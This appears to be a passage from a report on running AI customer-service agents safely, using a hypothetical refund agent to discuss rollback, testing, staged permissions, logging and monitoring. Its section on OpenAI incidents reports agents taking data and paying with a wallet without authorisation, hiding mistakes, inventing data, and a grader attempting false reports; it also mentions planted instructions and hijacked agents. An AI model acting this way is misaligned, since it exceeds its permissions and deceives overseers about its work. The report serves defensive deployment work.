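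A log kept by the agent's own software was much less useful. Sah and colleagues tested a method that recorded every change the agent requested but couldn't look up what had happened at the service. It recovered in 43.9% of the runs that the agent could complete without a fault, compared with 42.8% for plain retries. For a refund, the log shows only that the harness sent the request, not whether the customer received the money.

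### What undo can't reach

Restoring files or a database doesn't recall an email that the agent has since sent. *Cordon* (2026), another transaction system for agents, therefore guarantees rollback only for local state that it can restore. It holds outside actions until the transaction has passed its checks. Once it releases those actions, it can only audit or compensate for them.

People and other systems may also have acted on the change before the agent reverses it. After order 4502 is cancelled, the warehouse may sell its last toaster to somebody else, and reinstating the order won't bring the toaster back. Restoring an old copy of the order record would be worse, because it could erase an address that a colleague has entered since.

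Several agents working at once make such conflicts more likely. Mohammadi and colleagues had some agents cancel a simulated order while others changed its details. Without transactions, there were three conflicting changes per run with four agents and seven with eight. Locking the order during each call didn't help, because an agent could read the order, spend time planning and then act on old information. Atomix rejects a change if the data has changed since the agent read it, and there were no conflicts in the runs that used it. The refund agent's harness can do a simpler check by rereading the order before it reinstates anything, and passing the case to staff if something unexpected has changed.

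A compensating action can also fail or time out like any other call. If reinstating the toaster order times out and the harness repeats it without checking, the shop may send two toasters. Each compensating action therefore needs its own key and retry limit. When one still fails, Atomix marks the effect as unresolved and reports it to an operator. It does the same when a transaction contains two irreversible actions and only the first succeeds. The refund and the email are such a pair. They go through separate companies' systems, so no software on the shop's side can guarantee that both happen or neither does.

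Giving an agent tools to undo its actions can make it more dangerous. The refund agent could reverse a mistaken refund if it had a tool for charging customers' cards, but a hijacked or mistaken agent could then take money from customers. Staff should reverse mistaken refunds instead, even though this is slower.

*Always-On Agents* recommends linking every external action to the records that justified it. If a shop finds that its refund rules contained a mistake for two weeks, it can list the refunds that relied on the faulty rules without searching every conversation. Staff can then decide which customers to contact and whether to ask for any money back.

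## How developers test, release and run agents

Most of the evidence on individual controls comes from simulations. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of how teams run agents for real users. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom described a system in production or in a pilot.

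### How teams controlled agents in 2025

Most of these agents had little freedom. In the survey, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used structured workflows, in which developers set the sequence of tasks. For example, one insurance agent always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order. It works freely only within each task. The one team that let its agent explore without a set workflow kept it in a sandbox and tested its output rigorously.

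Eleven of the teams described how they limit the damage an agent can do.

| Design | Teams | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only agent | 6 | An agent diagnoses outages and proposes a fix, which engineers carry out |
| Sandbox | 3 | An agent rewrites code in a copy of the system, and the changes go live only after software has verified them |
| Restricted interface | 1 | An agent calls simplified functions that hide the live tools behind them |
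| The user's own permissions | 1 | An agent can open only what its user can open, though the team found this hard to enforce |

The refund agent already has a restricted interface, since `issue_refund` exposes only one function of the payment service. A read-only version would draft each refund for a member of staff to issue.

People also did most of the checking. About 74% of the surveyed systems relied on human evaluation, and 52% used a model as a judge, usually alongside people. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected results) and instead compared versions on live users or asked experts for feedback. Some teams have little choice because their agents' mistakes can take a long time to appear. A developer can compile and test a coding agent's work within minutes, but the insurance team may learn of a mistake only when it causes a financial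 loss or delays a patient's approval.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a later interview study, also found that teams rely heavily on user feedback. Thirteen of its participants had tried automated tests, which practitioners often called "bordering on useless". Those tests included public leaderboards and general-purpose text scores, so the complaint is not a reason to skip tests built from a team's own cases.

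Pan and colleagues found their participants through professional networks and events for agent builders, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Survey questions were optional, and only 31 people answered the one about evaluation. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share relying on people for evaluation could plausibly be from 57% to 86%. The researchers studied only systems that had reached users, so they can't tell whether abandoned projects had looser controls or whether tight control is why the deployed agents work. About half of the agents served a company's own employees, who are less likely than strangers to lie to an agent for money.

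### Longer runs in 2026

Some companies now let agents work much longer on their own. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode, already the default for Claude Code on several plans, would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default.

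Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, describes three customers. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, ran an agent from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and it proposed three code changes. Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, uses auto mode for unattended jobs such as compiling daily notes. Garner Health has rolled out Claude Code to all 550 employees, with auto mode as the default. Anthropic also describes an agent at Adobe that builds and checks pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries.

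All four accounts come from the vendor, which chose the customers and didn't report how many harmful actions occurred at any of them. Anthropic also says that auto mode users on business plans submit about 25% more code changes, but the people who adopted it may already have been more productive.

Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct. False alarms alone could produce the same figure. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, as it did in Anthropic's March tests, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one false block.

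Even these customers keep people in control of actions that are hard to undo. At Nuro and Adobe, an engineer reviews the agent's code changes before they go live. Nuro's engineers also block the most dangerous commands. A cloud engineer at Gusto goes back to checking every call by hand when an agent touches live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and one of Nuro's engineers reviews such messages personally.

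The customers' agents therefore take many more steps than most of those in the 2025 survey, but a person still decides at the point where the work reaches the outside world. The refund agent reaches that point early, because `issue_refund` sends money to the customer's bank account with no draft stage first. The longer runs at Nuro are therefore a poor guide to how much freedom it should have.

Governments advise more caution than either group of companies shows. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. But 69% of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey were already retrieving confidential data. A shop that followed the guidance strictly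 wouldn't deploy the refund agent, because it reads customers' records and moves money. The agencies don't report measurements to support this limit, but they give useful advice for a shop that deploys the agent anyway. They recommend starting with narrow access, widening it as evaluations justify, and taking it back after failures.

### Replaying cases and breaking tools

A release procedure for the refund agent could have five steps:

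1. Replay past cases against simulated tools.
2. Repeat each case several times, in different words.
3. Make the tools fail.
4. Run the agent on live cases without write access.
5. Widen its permissions one tool at a time.

For the replay, the shop needs a set of closed cases with known right answers. Pan and colleagues found that teams in different fields had arrived at the same way to build one. They start with a small set of agreed answers, collect real interactions and have experts add the useful ones. The refund agent's set should include easy claims as well as partly refunded orders, missing order numbers, claims made after 30 days and delivery notes with planted instructions. The shop should hide some cases from whoever writes the prompt, or the test may only measure how well the prompt fits cases the writer has already seen.

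Staff should check the expected answers first, because past decisions can be wrong. Published benchmarks can also contain errors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

The score should come from the simulated payment records, since an agent can report a refund it never made. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes a public institution that tested ten models before choosing one. The institution counted files that contradicted the official records as failures, and chose one of the least productive models because none of its files contradicted them. The study also found that agents told to act tended to do so without reading first. The shop should therefore check that the agent read the order and the policy before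 proposing a payment, even when the amount was right.

Repeating a test case matters because an agent may pass it once and fail it the next time. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on 15 models and scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. Developers have to read it together with the success rate to tell those last two cases apart.

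Consistency was low for every model, even with the temperature set to zero where the models allowed it. Overall reliability, which also covered robustness and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence, improved only slightly across two years of model releases. It improved more on customer service tasks than on open-ended research tasks.

The researchers also worded each task in five ways, and some models' success rates varied noticeably with the wording. Customers phrase the same complaint in many ways, so the shop should replay their original messages instead of summaries.

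In another test, Rabanser and colleagues introduced tool and login faults with a probability of 20%, and most models succeeded nearly as often as usual. Models did much worse in the experiments with planted faults described earlier, probably because many of those faults were permanent or produced no error message. A random fault may also miss the moment that matters most, such as the seconds after a payment. The shop should plant each fault at a chosen point and decide beforehand what the records should show.

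| Planted fault | What the simulated records should show |
|---|---|
| `read_order` fails twice, then works | The right refund, with no hand-over to staff |
| `issue_refund` times out after paying | Exactly one refund |
| The payment service refuses the key | No refund, and a case with staff that gives the reason |
| `read_order` returns another customer's order | No refund |
| The check on refunds crashes | No refund until the check works again |
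| The order changes while a request awaits approval | No refund without a new approval |

Dollar amounts need extra test cases at or near each limit, such as $49.99, $50 and $500.01. Rabanser and colleagues had a model look for rule violations in the τ-bench runs, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind across all the agents. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare.

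### How much a test can prove

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent is dependable. τ-bench offers a stricter measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* independent runs. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, pass^k is *p*ᵏ. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time passes eight runs in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, which is almost 100% for the same agent over eight runs.

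The refund agent may handle eight customers with complaints like the kettle case, rather than the same case eight times. On this measure, there is a 57% chance that it handles at least one of them wrongly. To have a 90% chance of handling all eight correctly, it would have to succeed in about 98.7% of individual runs.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^8 scores. Suppose one succeeds 90% of the time on every kind of case, while another always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth. If the kinds are equally common, both agents average 90%, but pass^8 averaged over the ten kinds is 43% for the first and 90% for the second. The shop can fix the second agent with one rule that sends the tenth kind of case to staff. No such rule would fix the first agent, because its failures could occur in any kind of case.

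An agent can pass every test and still fail in use. If its true error rate were 1%, it would have a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of getting through 300 independent trials without paying anybody wrongly. After 300 clean trials, the shop can therefore rule out only error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, *n* trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate, so ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials.

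The trials also have to be independent and resemble future cases. Running 30 cases ten times each produces 300 results, but they give little evidence of how the agent would handle a 31st kind of case. Tests also can't cover types of fraud that people invent later.

Whether a 1% error rate is acceptable depends on how much harm each error does. If the agent pays 40 refunds a day, averaging $30, that rate costs the shop about $12 a day. The same rate could be intolerable for large refunds or deleted records, and a shop is unlikely to run enough tests to show that such errors happen less than once in 10,000 cases. For those actions it has to rely on hard limits and human approval, whatever the agent's test score.

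### Widening permissions tool by tool

After the simulated tests, the agent can work in shadow mode, in which it reads live cases but its write calls go to a simulator. Staff handle the same cases without seeing the agent's proposals, so their decisions are independent of the agent's. When an employee and the agent disagree, a second employee should decide who was right, since the agent may have noticed something the first employee missed. Shadow mode can't show how customers would respond to the agent's messages, because they receive only the staff's replies.

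The shop can then open the tools in stages. The numbers here are examples.

| Stage | What the agent may do | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Read live orders and send write calls to a simulator | 300 different cases without a wrong payment |
| Drafts | Propose refunds, cancellations and emails, all of which staff approve | 300 more cases in which staff correct no amount or recipient |
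| Emails | Send emails automatically once a refund has gone through | Two weeks without a wrong message |
| Small refunds | Refund damaged goods under $50 automatically, up to $200 a day | 300 reviewed refunds with few enough errors for the shop |
| Full limits | Pay all refunds under $50 automatically, up to $2,000 a day | Larger refunds and cancellations stay with staff |

In the draft stage, a clean record partly reflects the reviewers' attention, so the shop should mix in a few fake requests here too.

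Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents should have to be more reliable the more freely they act. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks can be a useful assistant while a person checks its work, but may be unacceptable without those checks. They suggest that companies set minimum scores an agent must reach before it moves from a pilot to full use, as aviation regulators do for aircraft systems. A team that optimises for those scores could still miss other faults, so the researchers consider passing necessary but not sufficient.

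### Controls that failed at OpenAI

Failures can go unnoticed for months, even at a company that builds the models. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents ignored instructions or acted without authorisation. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. It added four cases that week, all from June, and hadn't known about three of them until August or September. In one, an agent took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that testers hadn't given it.

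*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes cases OpenAI had disclosed a month earlier, in which agents hid mistakes, invented missing data or uploaded files to public websites without asking. OpenAI said this happened because its security controls had not been good enough to catch the behaviour and its models had improved faster than it expected.

Most of the cases arose while OpenAI was training or testing models, so they can't be used to estimate how often a customer's support agent would fail. In the best-known case, agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI had deliberately removed or reduced some safeguards for that test (Fortune, 2026). The cases are still good evidence that a developer can misjudge what its controls will stop, and that the failure may not be visible at the time.

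These cases also show the risk of leaving grading to a model. In the hospital-data case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's answers as correct and didn't consistently flag what the agent had done to get them. In a case from October, a grader tried to submit false reports. A shop that uses a model to score its refund agent should compare a sample of the scores with the payment records.

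OpenAI has since cut off models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation. It has also extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation, and it lets any employee report a suspected incident. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. A shop could set similar deadlines for telling affected customers.

Lists of known incidents are bound to be incomplete. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, based its collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents* mostly on what companies chose to publish. It says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

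### What to log

The harness should record enough for somebody to reconstruct a refund without asking the agent:

- the versions of the model, prompt, tools and refund policy
- each call the model proposed, and the call the harness actually sent
- the decision of every check, including checks that crashed or never ran
- who approved the call, when, and what the screen showed
- each result, error and retry, with the idempotency key
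- the payment service's own record of the refund

Frameworks supply part of this. The Agents SDK records which tools and agents ran and which guardrails were triggered, according to OpenAI's *Building agents*. The shop still has to add the payment service's record.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep information for later investigators and notes that a model's written reasoning can help identify causes. In two of the cases Forlini describes, the reasoning included doubts about whether an action was permitted or ethical, but the model took the action anyway. A log of tool calls alone would not have recorded these doubts, though written reasoning doesn't prove why an agent acted.

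The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. They also suggest comparing the agent's reports with independent system logs. For the shop, that would be the payment service's list of refunds.

Somebody also has to review the records. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a model score its confidence in each response. Experts then review the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest. The random sample can reveal errors in responses that the model scored highly. If 2% of automatic refunds are wrong and the shop reviews 20 at random each day, a week's sample has a 94% chance of containing at least one wrong refund, though the reviewer still has to recognise it.

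There is little evidence about which automatic alarms work best. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of published work, found only nine sources that had evaluated their methods in live use, and little evaluation of methods for generative AI. OpenAI offers a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work, and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. Like any check that runs in parallel with the agent, the monitor may react only after an action, such as a refund, has gone through.

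### When to narrow permissions again

The shop's test results apply only to the system it tested. Pan and colleagues report that newer models sometimes broke agents whose prompts and tests were developed for an older one, and that some teams therefore ran both models. The shop should pin the model version if the provider allows it, and keep the old version until the new one has passed the same tests.

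| Change or event | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model, or an update to the current one | Staff approve every refund until the replay tests pass |
| A new prompt, tool or refund policy | Staff approve the actions it affects until the tests pass |
| A duplicate refund, or one that no rule or person approved | `issue_refund` stops until staff find the cause |
| Too many errors in the random sample | The agent returns to the previous stage |
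| A sudden rise in refunds or blocked calls | Automatic refunds pause and staff get an alert |
| The log or a required check stops working | All write calls stop |

The harness should make the urgent changes itself, because an agent running at night can repeat a wrong refund many times before anybody arrives. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and say that agents should never be able to change their own permissions. Only a person should widen the permissions again, after the agent has passed the tests for that stage.

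Somebody could deliberately trigger the automatic pause by flooding the agent with obvious attacks, leaving honest customers waiting. Sending those customers' cases to staff limits the harm, provided the shop has enough people to handle them. If false alarms pause the agent every few days, the shop should change the threshold openly, or employees may start switching the rule off.

A restriction also has to apply to runs that have already started. The agencies' guidance gives a hypothetical example of a support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. After an attacker compromises one of its components, the agent can still use account functions that should need a new check each time, and the damage spreads to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The refund agent's harness should look up the current permissions before every write call, including calls from runs that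 were already waiting for approval when the permissions changed.
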